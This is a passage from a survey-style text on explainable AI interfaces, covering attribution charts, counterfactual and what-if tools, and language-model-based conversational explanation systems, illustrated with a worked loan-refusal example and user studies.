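All these displays become harder to interpret when features carry overlapping information. Suppose the bank adds annual salary to the loan model, which already includes monthly income. Training could split the old income weight evenly between the two features, and the applicant's chart would show two bars at −0.4 instead of one at −0.8. The scores would stay the same, but income would drop from the longest bar to the two shortest. Kaur and colleagues planted a duplicate like this in a dataset by recording education twice, and only 3 of the 11 data scientists they observed noticed the problem.

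Correlation can also produce weights that look wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an apartment-price model in which the total number of rooms had a negative weight. This compensated for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model counted separately. A buyer reading the chart could easily conclude that an extra room makes a flat cheaper.

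SHAP also requires a choice about how to treat a feature that the calculation leaves out. The software can fill in values from other applicants regardless of this applicant's known features, or use only values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent.

The loan model ignores job changes, so the first approach gives the refused applicant's job changes an attribution of zero. But if people who often change jobs tend to earn less, learning that the applicant has done so lowers the expected score, and the second approach can attribute the refusal partly to job changes. The resulting chart would reflect a real pattern among applicants, but it would be as wrong about what the model computes as a letter citing job changes. However, the first approach can test the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Partial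 dependence curves have the same weakness, since a curve for bathrooms would include the predicted price of a tiny studio with three bathrooms.

Different attribution methods often rank features differently, even for the same model and case. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. An interface that lets users switch between methods will often show them these disagreements, so it needs to explain how the methods' assumptions differ.

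### What interaction adds

An easy improvement is to sort the bars by length and hide the short ones until the user asks for them, since there is evidence that irrelevant details weaken the effect of relevant ones. Drilling down connects the global and local views. For example, a data scientist might average the size of the attributions over all applicants, see that credit history matters a lot, and click its bar to list the applicants whose credit history counted most against them.

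Someone with thousands of cases also needs help deciding which to examine. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks a small set of cases whose explanations cover the important features without much repetition. In their experiment, people compared explanations from two text classifiers and guessed which would work better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when they saw cases picked this way than with random ones.

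When users pick a comparison case, they are also picking the baseline, so the applicant can ask about the neighbour without knowing the term "baseline". Filtering the data can also change the baseline, but less obviously. Suppose a loan officer who suspects the model is unfair to young people filters the data to applicants under 25, whose credit histories average two years. If the software recalculates the baseline from this group, the refused applicant's credit history bar shrinks from −0.6 to zero. The model still penalises short histories, but the officer can no longer see this in the chart. The page should either keep the original baseline or show clearly that it has changed.

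### How data scientists read the charts

Kaur and colleagues studied how well professionals understand two widely used tools, the SHAP software package and a package for additive models. From interviews with data scientists, they chose six common problems, such as badly filled-in missing values. They then gave each of 11 data scientists one of the tools and a model that predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and asked questions that should have revealed the problems. Participants could explore the data freely, but found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

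For one of the planted problems, the researchers replaced the age of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the overall average, which created a strange spike in the chart at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested whether they knew what the charts displayed. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 54.6 percent didn't understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Participants gave more correct answers with less mental effort when using the additive-model charts than the SHAP charts, although the two tools explained different models.

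For about half of the survey participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they considered it about as ready for use as the others did. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. The survey used fixed charts, so it didn't test whether interaction would help. However, one of the 11 observed data scientists wanted to question the tool and asked, "can the tool follow up?"

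### Visible weights and unnoticed errors

A correct reading of a chart doesn't guarantee a better decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed and, with one exception, the same predicted prices.

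In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting the model's output (forward simulation). This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that white-box displays improve quiz scores. But the participants who saw these weights followed the model's advice no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without its weights, even though everyone would have done better on average by simply accepting the predictions.

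The last apartment, included to test whether participants would correct the model, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

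The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants guessed every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The harm therefore seems to come less from the weights themselves than from the attention they take up. The researchers suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, which is an argument for interactive displays, but they did not test this idea. They also studied only lay people and one kind of model.

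### Newer studies of novices and of local explanations

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, added three displays to DashAI, a program for building models without writing code: a partial dependence curve, a SHAP chart and a permutation importance chart. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In a study of 10 novices and 10 experts, all 20 managed to produce and analyse the permutation chart, 18 the curve and 16 the SHAP chart.

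Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, and experts were more likely to find them incomplete, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the explanations increased confidence in the model. However, the study had no comparison group without explanations, and its trust questionnaire had questionable reliability, so it is better evidence that people could operate the displays than that the displays changed their trust.

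Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with AI advice. They compared local feature attributions with what they call model-centric explanations. When the AI was right, participants' odds of deciding correctly were 46 percent higher with local attributions. High stated confidence from the AI nearly tripled the odds.

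When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, local attributions reduced overreliance among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thinking, but increased it among those who do. This finding rests on only 133 decisions. The comparison between local and global explanations is also imperfect, because the loan participants in the model-centric group saw if-then rules that each covered one prediction and cases similar to it, so neither group saw an explanation of the whole model.

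## Letting users change the inputs and see what happens

In a what-if simulation, the user chooses which input to change, while in a counterfactual explanation the software chooses. A simulation suits people who already have a change in mind. For example, if the refused applicant hopes to lower the debt ratio from 40 to 30 percent, a page can show that the probability of approval would rise from 0.23 to 0.33. A counterfactual explanation is more useful to people who don't know where to start. The software is meant to find the smallest change that leads to approval, but someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change.

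### Editing an input

To let users edit an input, a page only has to rerun the model with the new value and keep the other inputs the same. Cheng and colleagues mention an early example, Prospector, which Krause and colleagues built to show data scientists how any given feature affects a model's predictions. Google's What-If Tool offers both editing and searching. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of editing in which a user wonders whether a person would get a loan if their capital gain were 20,000 instead of 3,411. The user enters the new figure, and the tool reruns the model.

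The page should show the probability as well as the decision. With a debt ratio of 30 percent the applicant is still refused, so a page that shows only the decision would look unchanged. A participant in one of Cheng and colleagues' design workshops complained that it was unclear whether the tool had registered a change. The researchers added a loading animation and made the page refresh the decision after every edit, even if the decision stayed the same.

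Keeping the original case in view also helps. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, showed the real profile next to the edited one in an interface for predicting whether defendants would break the law again. In a pilot study with 15 people, some ignored the controls unless prompted, while others played with them for a long time. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". In response, the researchers added a video of an example and a counter showing how many cases the user had explored.

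People who change one input at a time can miss solutions that need two changes. If the applicant changes only the income, to 3,500 euros, the probability is 0.31. Changing only the debt ratio, to 24 percent, gives 0.40. Both results are refusals, so the applicant might give up, but the two changes together bring the score to exactly 0, which is enough for approval. With three features, a patient user would probably find this combination, but with fifteen there are far too many combinations to try by hand.

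### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a problem that standard machine learning software can solve. The software looks for the new input x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, x′ is the new input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wants. For the refused applicant, x is (3, 40, 2) and y′ is 0.5. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and d is the distance between x and x′. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance.

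The software starts from random values for x′ and adjusts them step by step, much as it would adjust a network's weights in training. If λ is small, the best x′ stays close to the original input and misses the target. The software therefore raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough to y′. A complicated model can have several places where no small step improves the result, so Wachter and colleagues repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best answer.

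For the loan model, simple algebra gives the same answers. The applicant's score has to rise by 1.2, and any of the changes in this table would achieve that. The last three columns show the total distance, which is the sum of the differences, for three ways of recording the same facts.

| Change that leads to approval | Income in thousands of euros, debt in percent | Income in euros, debt in percent | Income in thousands of euros, debt as a fraction |
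|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 4,500 euros | 1.5 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Debt ratio of 16 percent | 24 | 24 | 0.24 |
| Credit history of 8 years | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Income of 3,500 euros and debt ratio of 24 percent | 16.5 | 516 | 0.66 |

The smallest change is a higher income in the first column, a longer credit history in the second and a lower debt ratio in the third. The applicant and the model's decisions are the same in all three, so the same person could receive three different pieces of advice depending only on how a programmer stored the data.

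To remove this dependence on units, Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is a measure of how much the feature varies among people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MAD is 1,000 euros for income, 10 percentage points for the debt ratio and 3 years for credit history. The distances are then 1.5 for the income change, 2.0 for credit history, 2.1 for the combination and 2.4 for the debt ratio. These distances are the same whatever the units, but they now depend on the other applicants. If applicants' debt ratios varied twice as much, the distance for the debt change would halve to 1.2, and paying off debt would become the smallest change even though it would be no easier for this applicant.

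The answer also depends on how the formula combines the differences. Adding them up, as above, tends to give answers that change only one or two features. Squaring them first tends to give many small changes. With the same three MADs, the closest approved case would then have an income of about 3,770 euros, a debt ratio of about 35 percent and a credit history of about 3.7 years. This answer is harder to explain, and the applicant would have to change three things at once.

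Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance measure affects the suggested changes, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For one student with a high prediction, the search using unscaled squared distance cut the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With distance scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD), it left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

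### Plausible, actionable and varied suggestions

A nearby input is useful only if someone could have it. For another of the law students, the unscaled search proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4, far above the normal range. It also produced values such as 0.3 for race, which the dataset recorded only as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed the second problem by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. In a second example, on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within its range in the training data.

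Even these limits allow combinations that never occur in reality, and the problem is worse with images. The same kind of search can find a barely visible change to a photograph that makes a classifier give it an entirely different label. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation and often study it as an attack. One safeguard is to search only real cases, for example by finding the approved applicant who most resembles the refused one. Such a case is certain to be possible, but it may involve a larger change than is needed to alter the decision.

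A suggestion is actionable if the person receiving it could carry it out. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) let users specify which features may change and within what range. Users can also give a feature a custom weight, so that a change they would find difficult counts as a larger distance. If the applicant locks credit history and says that an income above 3,500 euros is unrealistic, the search can still propose 3,500 euros with a debt ratio of 24 percent. Mothilal and colleagues regard an interactive interface as the ideal way to set the relative scale of features, because people can't tell from the data alone how hard a change is. Getting a new university degree, for instance, is hard no matter how many other people have one.

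Locking features that nobody can change makes the advice more useful, but it can also hide discrimination. In the law school example, the closest counterfactual for each of the two Black students included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. An auditor should therefore be able to run the search with protected features unlocked. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race played no part, as Wachter and colleagues point out. The same network produced counterfactuals for the three white students that left race unchanged.

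Offering several suggestions makes it more likely that one of them will suit the user. Wachter and colleagues propose using the different answers that come from different random starts. That wouldn't help much with the loan model, because its single best answer is the same wherever the search begins. Mothilal and colleagues' method, called DiCE, instead makes variety part of what the software optimises. For a set of suggestions, it minimises:

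average penalty for missing the target + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between each pair of suggestions. With only two suggestions, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. DiCE calculates this distance by averaging the scaled differences over the features instead of adding them up. Using the same MADs as before, the pair "income of 4,500 euros" and "debt ratio of 16 percent" has a diversity of 0.81. The pair "income of 4,500 euros" and "income of 4,600 euros" has a diversity of only 0.06, so replacing one of them with a more distant suggestion would increase diversity.

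DiCE also treats the target differently, and stops penalising a suggestion once its score reaches 1, which is a probability of 0.73 in the loan model. Getting as close as possible to a probability of 1 would require much larger changes than people need to make. Stopping at 0.73 leaves a safety margin above the cut-off of 0.5, but an applicant who wanted to reach it through income alone would need 5,750 euros a month instead of 4,500.

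In tests on four datasets, including two about credit, DiCE produced more varied suggestions than earlier methods. Mothilal and colleagues also tested how much a user could learn from these suggestions, using a simple program in place of the user. The program classified new cases by the nearest example it had seen, and it approximated the model's nearby decisions about as well as LIME did. The test did not show whether people would draw the same conclusions from the examples.

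### The model's answer and the real world

A counterfactual comes directly from the model, so it accurately shows what the model would output if the inputs changed. Mothilal and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods such as LIME, which explain a simplified copy of the model. But a counterfactual does not guarantee what will happen if the person acts on it.

Changing one thing in real life often changes others. Suppose the debt ratio is monthly repayments divided by monthly income, so the applicant repays 1,200 euros a month. A pay rise would then also lower the debt ratio, and the model would approve the application at an income of about 3,920 euros a month. The figure of 4,500 euros assumes that the ratio stays at 40 percent, which would happen only if repayments grew in proportion to income. Here the counterfactual exaggerates the pay rise the applicant needs, but the same error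 can also produce impossible advice, such as Mothilal and colleagues' example of a suggestion to get a higher degree while becoming younger. They propose removing such suggestions with a filter based on known causal relationships.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately don't use a causal model. They argue that an accurate one is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. If the applicant's true debt ratio is 15 percent and the bank recorded 40, the counterfactual about 16 percent shows that the mistake changed the decision. Correcting a record doesn't affect income or credit history, so it makes sense to treat the features as independent. This is a good argument for using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a much weaker one for using them as advice.

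DiCE also assumes that the model stays the same. If an applicant waits six years to build up a credit history of eight years, the bank may well have retrained the model or moved the cut-off by then. The bank may also make checks that are not part of the model. It is therefore safer for a page to say "the model would have approved this application" than "you will get the loan if you do this". The safer wording can still help explain a decision. The EU's top court has accepted that it may be enough to tell people how changes in the data would have altered the result. A bank that offers unlimited what-if queries also has to consider that applicants may use them to game the model.

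### Effects on understanding

Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment, in which interactive displays improved people's understanding, is among the best evidence for editable inputs. A control group saw only a list of the attributes that the algorithm considered, while the other groups used the four interfaces. All 199 participants then answered 12 questions. Five were about predicting the algorithm's decisions, and four were about which change would most improve an applicant's chances. The other three were about attributes with hidden names, so that participants couldn't rely on common-sense beliefs, such as that better grades must help.

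| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Cheng and colleagues report that users of interactive interfaces gave 2.06 more correct answers and took 4.75 minutes longer than users of static ones, and that white-box interfaces added 1.09 correct answers. These figures match the group results only if the control group was counted with the black-box static group. When only the four interfaces are compared, the differences are smaller, at about 1.6 answers and 4.3 minutes for interactivity and about 0.7 answers for white-box displays. The benefit of interactivity is still substantial, but the case for white-box displays looks weaker.

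The black-box static interface's gain of 0.55 correct answers over the control was not statistically significant, according to the paper's results table, although the text says all four interfaces significantly improved understanding. Scrolling through twenty past decisions may teach people very little about how an algorithm works. Even the most successful group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

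Participants' comments suggest why none of the interfaces increased trust. Some disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision, or thought it would overlook exceptional cases. Seeing how the algorithm responds to a higher test score doesn't address either concern.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm* (Zhou, Sheng and Howley, 2020), had a less encouraging result. It compared two versions of an explanation of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), an algorithm that estimates whether a student has mastered a skill. BKT updates its estimate after each answer and allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. The explanation showed this as liquid flowing from vials into a beaker. In the interactive version, users could make an imaginary student answer correctly or incorrectly and watch the level change. The static version replaced these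 controls with a few sentences of text.

Interactivity had no significant overall effect on test scores among the 88 participants whose answers the researchers kept. An effect favouring the static version appeared only when the analysis took education into account. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the benefit of their interfaces did not depend on education.

Zhou and colleagues' result is fragile, because the subgroups contained between 4 and 24 people. The static version's largest leads were among the 11 participants who had only finished high school and the 9 with master's degrees. Among the 35 with bachelor's degrees, the largest group, the two versions did almost equally well. The studies' results may also differ because Cheng and colleagues' static users had to work out the pattern from examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues' could read an explanation of it. Designers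 who already know the main lesson might do well to state it in a sentence and let users check it with the controls.

### Effects on decisions

Understanding a model is useful to a decision-maker only if it helps them judge when to follow it. Liu and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this, using three datasets. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the conditions of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or what a person's profession was from a short online biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, split into six groups that differed in the explanations they saw (none, static or interactive) during training and while making predictions.

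The static explanations coloured the important features and showed the AI's prediction. With the interactive ones, participants could also change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. Participants in the interactive groups spent about 12 minutes on the study, compared with 7 for the others.

People's predictions were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones in any of the three tasks. Interactive explanations also didn't reduce overreliance. But on both defendant datasets, people with interactive explanations were more likely to say the AI's help was useful. A company that judged its what-if page by a satisfaction survey could easily conclude, wrongly, that the page was improving decisions.

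One likely reason is that editing an input shows what the model would predict, but not whether the prediction would be right. Liu and colleagues trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over. It was right about 68 percent of the time for defendants in that age group, but only 55 percent of the time for younger ones, where guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. A user who moves the age slider down to 20 still gets a prediction, and the slider doesn't show that the training data included no one that young. A good page would mark the range of the training data on each control.

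The researchers also asked participants which features had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and previous convictions less often, than people who had seen static ones. They were also less likely to name each of the three features that correlated best with the real outcomes. In the reoffending task, people who had used interactive explanations named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suspect that interaction reinforced existing biases, perhaps because people used the controls to explore features they already had opinions about.

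This part of the study was exploratory and relied on what people said about their own reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that race was among the features that best predicted the outcome in the reoffending data, so participants may have paid attention to it partly because of what they learned from the model. The finding is still a good reason to record which controls people use during testing, so that the design team can find out before launch if, for example, loan officers spend most of their time changing applicants' ages.

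### Questions that take several steps

Someone planning a real change usually asks more than one what-if question. Suppose the applicant's search returns a debt ratio of 16 percent. This is exactly on the boundary, so it makes sense to check what happens if something else gets slightly worse. If monthly income drops by 100 euros, the probability falls to 0.48 and the model rejects the application again. Searching again with some margin, the applicant finds that a debt ratio of 14 percent would be enough even with the lower income.

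Few tools let people carry a result from one step to the next in this way. For *PRAXA*, Gathani and colleagues collected 141 publications on what-if analysis from 2014 to 2024 and examined in detail the 134 that were not surveys. Users could edit inputs in 49 percent of the workflows. The system searched for inputs that would achieve a goal in only 17 percent, and another 19 percent involved comparing scenarios. Most systems handled one action and one response. None let users run a search and then test its result in one continuous process, so users had to copy the values across themselves.

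Gathani and colleagues argue that this does not match how people reason. They cite earlier research in which analysts combined several steps, but they did not observe users or measure how often users need to combine steps. Their publications also come from visualisation and interface design research, so commercial planning software may be more advanced. They suggest that researchers favour editable inputs partly because these are easier to build and evaluate. A search can have several correct answers, which makes a participant's work harder to mark.

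They propose a common vocabulary for what-if tools. Each step specifies the data, the model, the user's action and the system's response, and a later step can refer to an earlier result. The applicant's session would consist of "search for approval by changing debt", "take that result and lower income by 100 euros" and "search again with income at 2,900 euros". A simpler tool could provide much of the benefit with a list of saved scenarios and a button that opens any of them for editing.

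### What-if pages from plain-language requests

Language models can now write a what-if page in response to a question, so the bank would not have to predict every control an applicant might want. But the page could run without errors and still simulate the wrong change. For example, the applicant might ask what would happen if the debt ratio fell by 10 points, and the page might set the ratio to 10 percent instead. It would then show a probability of 0.57 and an approval, when the correct result is a probability of 0.33 and a refusal.

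In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that such mistakes were common. They wrote 405 what-if questions about five business datasets and recorded what each one required. They gave 150 of these questions to each of three language models, which had to write the whole page in one go. Depending on the model, 17 to 45 percent of attempts produced no working page. Of the working pages, 36 to 82 percent got at least one part of the question wrong, most often the goal or a limit the user had set.

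In one case, the question was how far two kinds of advertising would have to increase to push sales above 950,000 dollars. GPT-5 wrote a page with sliders and a chart, which gave the clear answer that the target was out of reach. A manager looking at the page would have had no reason to doubt this, but the code had tried only a narrow range of increases and had trained its model on the wrong set of weeks. A page built by the researchers' own method found a solution with predicted sales of about 1.25 million dollars.

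In the researchers' method, a language model first turns the question into a short specification with named entries for the outcome, the goal, the changes, the limits and the group of cases to include. Ordinary software then builds the page from the specification by fixed rules. Language models filled in only 52 percent of the specifications correctly at the first attempt, but their mistakes appear as wrong entries, which someone can find without reading code. When a person identified the type of error and the model tried again, the proportion of correct specifications rose to 80 percent. Without this help, the models were poor at working out what had gone wrong.

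Newer language models have replaced the ones in this study, so its error rates are probably out of date. A readable specification is useful even if errors are rare, because a mistake is hard to notice on a page that otherwise works. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users can check a specification, which in their format is a block of code-like text. For the loan applicant, the page could turn this text into a sentence above the result, such as "Debt ratio reduced by 10 points, from 40 to 30 percent; income and credit history unchanged".

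## Answering questions in conversation

Someone refused a loan may find it easier to type "why was I refused?" than to look for the right chart. A conversational system accepts the question as typed and replies in ordinary words, while separate software runs the bank's loan model and computes the explanation. Without that software, a language model could still produce convincing reasons for the refusal, but they might be unrelated to the loan model.

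### Grammars and templates

Older systems of this kind used three modules. One recognised what the user wanted, a dialogue manager kept track of the conversation, and a third filled in a prepared sentence. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the GUS architecture, after a dialogue program from 1977. In its example, a system called XAgent tells a user "You will not get the loan". When the user asks "Why?", XAgent replies that it isn't sure it understood the question.

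*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known system in this tradition, built for models that work on tables of data. TalkToModel translates each question into a small programming language with about two dozen operations, such as selecting cases, changing a feature or finding a counterfactual. For example, if a user asks which three features matter most among people over 35, it produces "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". Because operations can be combined, the language can express far more questions than a fixed list could.

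A grammar defines which combinations of operations are valid. To prepare TalkToModel for a new dataset, software inserts the dataset's feature names and values into 687 question templates. This produces between 20,000 and 40,000 questions with their translations, which are used to train a fairly small language model to translate questions. As the model generates a translation, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar. Every translation can therefore be executed, but it may still be wrong. On questions that crowd workers had rephrased, the best version produced exactly the right translation 63.5 to 76.8 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. For combinations of operations missing from the training examples, the figure was 24 to 51 percent.

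TalkToModel handles follow-up questions with operations that retrieve the last selection of cases or the user's last request. Its replies come from templates and always give the numbers the software computed. They also repeat the conditions the system applied, such as "for data with age greater than 30", so a user can notice if it has misunderstood the question.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning ten questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. Of the questions they answered, the healthcare workers got 91.8 percent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 percent right with the dashboard. They also gave up on fewer questions with TalkToModel. The median time per question for all participants was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.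 Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features themselves.

### How a language model calls tools

Newer language models can read a description of a function and write a call to it, so developers no longer need a special grammar or thousands of training questions. Nguyen and colleagues built SimXAI, a conversational layer that works this way and can be attached to existing explanation software. It uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained to call tools. The model can choose from 11 functions. One returns a prediction, and the other ten follow the categories of the XAI question bank, such as "why not" and "how to be that". Each function has a list of its inputs and a plain-language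 note about when to use it.

SimXAI answers a question in six steps:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a tool. If it doesn't, the model answers directly.
2. It picks one of the functions.
3. It fills in the function's arguments, meaning the values the function needs, from the question and the earlier dialogue.
4. If a value is still missing, it asks the user.
5. The explanation software runs the function and returns a result.
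6. The language model puts the result into words.

The table covers three questions in the refused applicant's case, assuming that the bank has connected SimXAI's functions to the loan model and that the applicant's record is already part of the dialogue. The three numbers in brackets are income in thousands of euros, debt ratio in percent and years of credit history.

| Question | Function call | Returned result |
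|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | get_local_explanation((3, 40, 2), refuse) | Compared with the average applicant: income −0.8, credit history −0.6, debt ratio −0.5 |
| What if my debt were 30? | explain_what_if((3, 30, 2)) | Probability 0.33, refuse |
| And 16? | explain_what_if((3, 16, 2)) | Probability 0.50, approve |

The third question contains only a number. To write the call, the language model has to take the debt ratio from the previous question and the other two values from the applicant's record. It then turns the result into a sentence such as "With a debt ratio of 16 percent, the model would just approve you".

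An answer can be wrong because the language model called the wrong function or misreported the result. It can also be wrong because the explanation software misdescribed the loan model. The language model would then repeat the error even if it called the right function and reported the result accurately.

### Wrong calls

Nguyen and colleagues show how a system can misread a follow-up question that depends on the previous one. A TalkToModel user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then "What if it was 105?". TalkToModel kept glucose at 50 and set the patient's body mass index to 105, which changed the prediction to diabetes. When SimXAI handled the dialogue, it correctly set glucose to 105, and the prediction stayed at no diabetes.

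The equivalent mistake at the bank would be to set the credit history to 16 years and leave the debt ratio at 30 percent. The loan model would return a probability of 0.89, and the applicant would hear that the model would approve the application. That answer is also correct for a debt ratio of 16 percent, but the applicant would think there was plenty of margin when there is none.

SimXAI chose the right function for 86 percent of 462 single questions and 88 percent of 26 questions in short dialogues. It scored 92.5 and 96 percent on two sets of longer dialogues, about text sentiment and heart rate, which contained only 71 questions in total. The longer dialogues were not necessarily harder, because GPT-5.1 wrote them, in some cases from a prompt that listed the 11 functions.

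These scores measure only whether the system chose the right function, so the mistake with the credit history would have counted as correct. A separate check of whether replies properly used the earlier dialogue would have been more likely to catch it. SimXAI passed that check for 91 percent of the sentiment questions that depended on context and 95 percent of the heart-rate ones.

Two related studies used a stricter test that also required the right arguments. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on questions about a building's energy use, and they got exact matches for 74 to 94 percent. The paper compares the top figure with TalkToModel's 76.8 percent, which came from different questions about a different model. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested six newer language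 models on 343 requests about a heart disease model, and they got the whole response right for 72 to 90 percent. Stronger models are available now, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the overall rates.

Many mistakes involved requests that the language model should have questioned. When a request left out a necessary detail, the models responded correctly in 50 to 91 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes assumed the user meant patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. A bank's chatbot that did this could give an applicant the explanation for someone else's refusal. The bank can prevent this by having ordinary software, not the language model, select the applicant's record based on the login.

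Some questions remain ambiguous however good the language model is. Suppose the applicant follows "And 16?" with "What if I earned 3,200?". If the debt ratio stays at 16 percent, the probability is 0.54 and the model approves the application. If the ratio returns to the real 40 percent, the probability is 0.26 and the model refuses it. A good reply would therefore state all the values used, as TalkToModel's templates do. Krjutškov and colleagues' assistant also shows users its planned function calls and briefly describes what it is about to do.

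### Misreported results

Templates guaranteed that a reply reported the result unchanged, but in a tool-calling system that writes its own replies, the language model can change the result while putting it into words. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the correct function output for 71 questions and judged whether it fully supported SimXAI's replies. It did for 93.6 percent of the replies about sentiment and 91.5 percent of those about heart rate.

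If errors in choosing a function and in reporting its result are independent, these figures mean that SimXAI gets both steps right for roughly 87 percent of questions. Because errors add up over a conversation, all three answers in a dialogue like the applicant's would then be free of both errors only about two thirds of the time.

The mistakes can also be systematic. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models use SHAP results to explain unfavourable decisions about people. On a set of German loan applications, the explanations correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant in 60.5 percent of cases with GPT-4o mini and 98 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the study's four datasets, 86 percent of such errors presented a helpful feature as a reason for the bad outcome.

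This could happen with the loan model. An applicant with an income of 2,000 euros, a debt ratio of 20 percent and five years of credit history has a probability of 0.40, so the model rejects the application. The debt ratio is better than average and adds 0.5 to the score. But a language model that relied on the usual association between debt and loan refusals could tell the applicant to pay off debt, when the whole problem is income.

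Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In data about employees, GPT-4o mini nearly always described one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage, although this experience had counted in the employees' favour. More women than men had this much experience. As a result, the model correctly said whether the most important feature counted for or against the person for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding gender from a language model did not generally remove such differences, because the errors came from other facts about the person. The two most faithful models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences of this kind between groups.

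A language model can misreport results even when it is told to stick to them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an applicant who asked for a loan as large as their annual income. A small language model received the main attributions with instructions to explain them, but its explanation left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. It also said that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing had raised the risk, when all three had lowered it. This is a single case with a weak model, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

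Pratama and Tseng suggest three automatic checks on the finished text. It must name only factors the software supplied, give each the right direction, and include the largest. If a reply fails, the system shows a template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that corrects the text. One language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, simple code compares these with the SHAP table, and another language model revises the text to fix the errors. The best version reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90 percent after three rounds. The extraction step can also make mistakes. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked a similar step by hand, they found it fully correct for 94 of 100 explanations.

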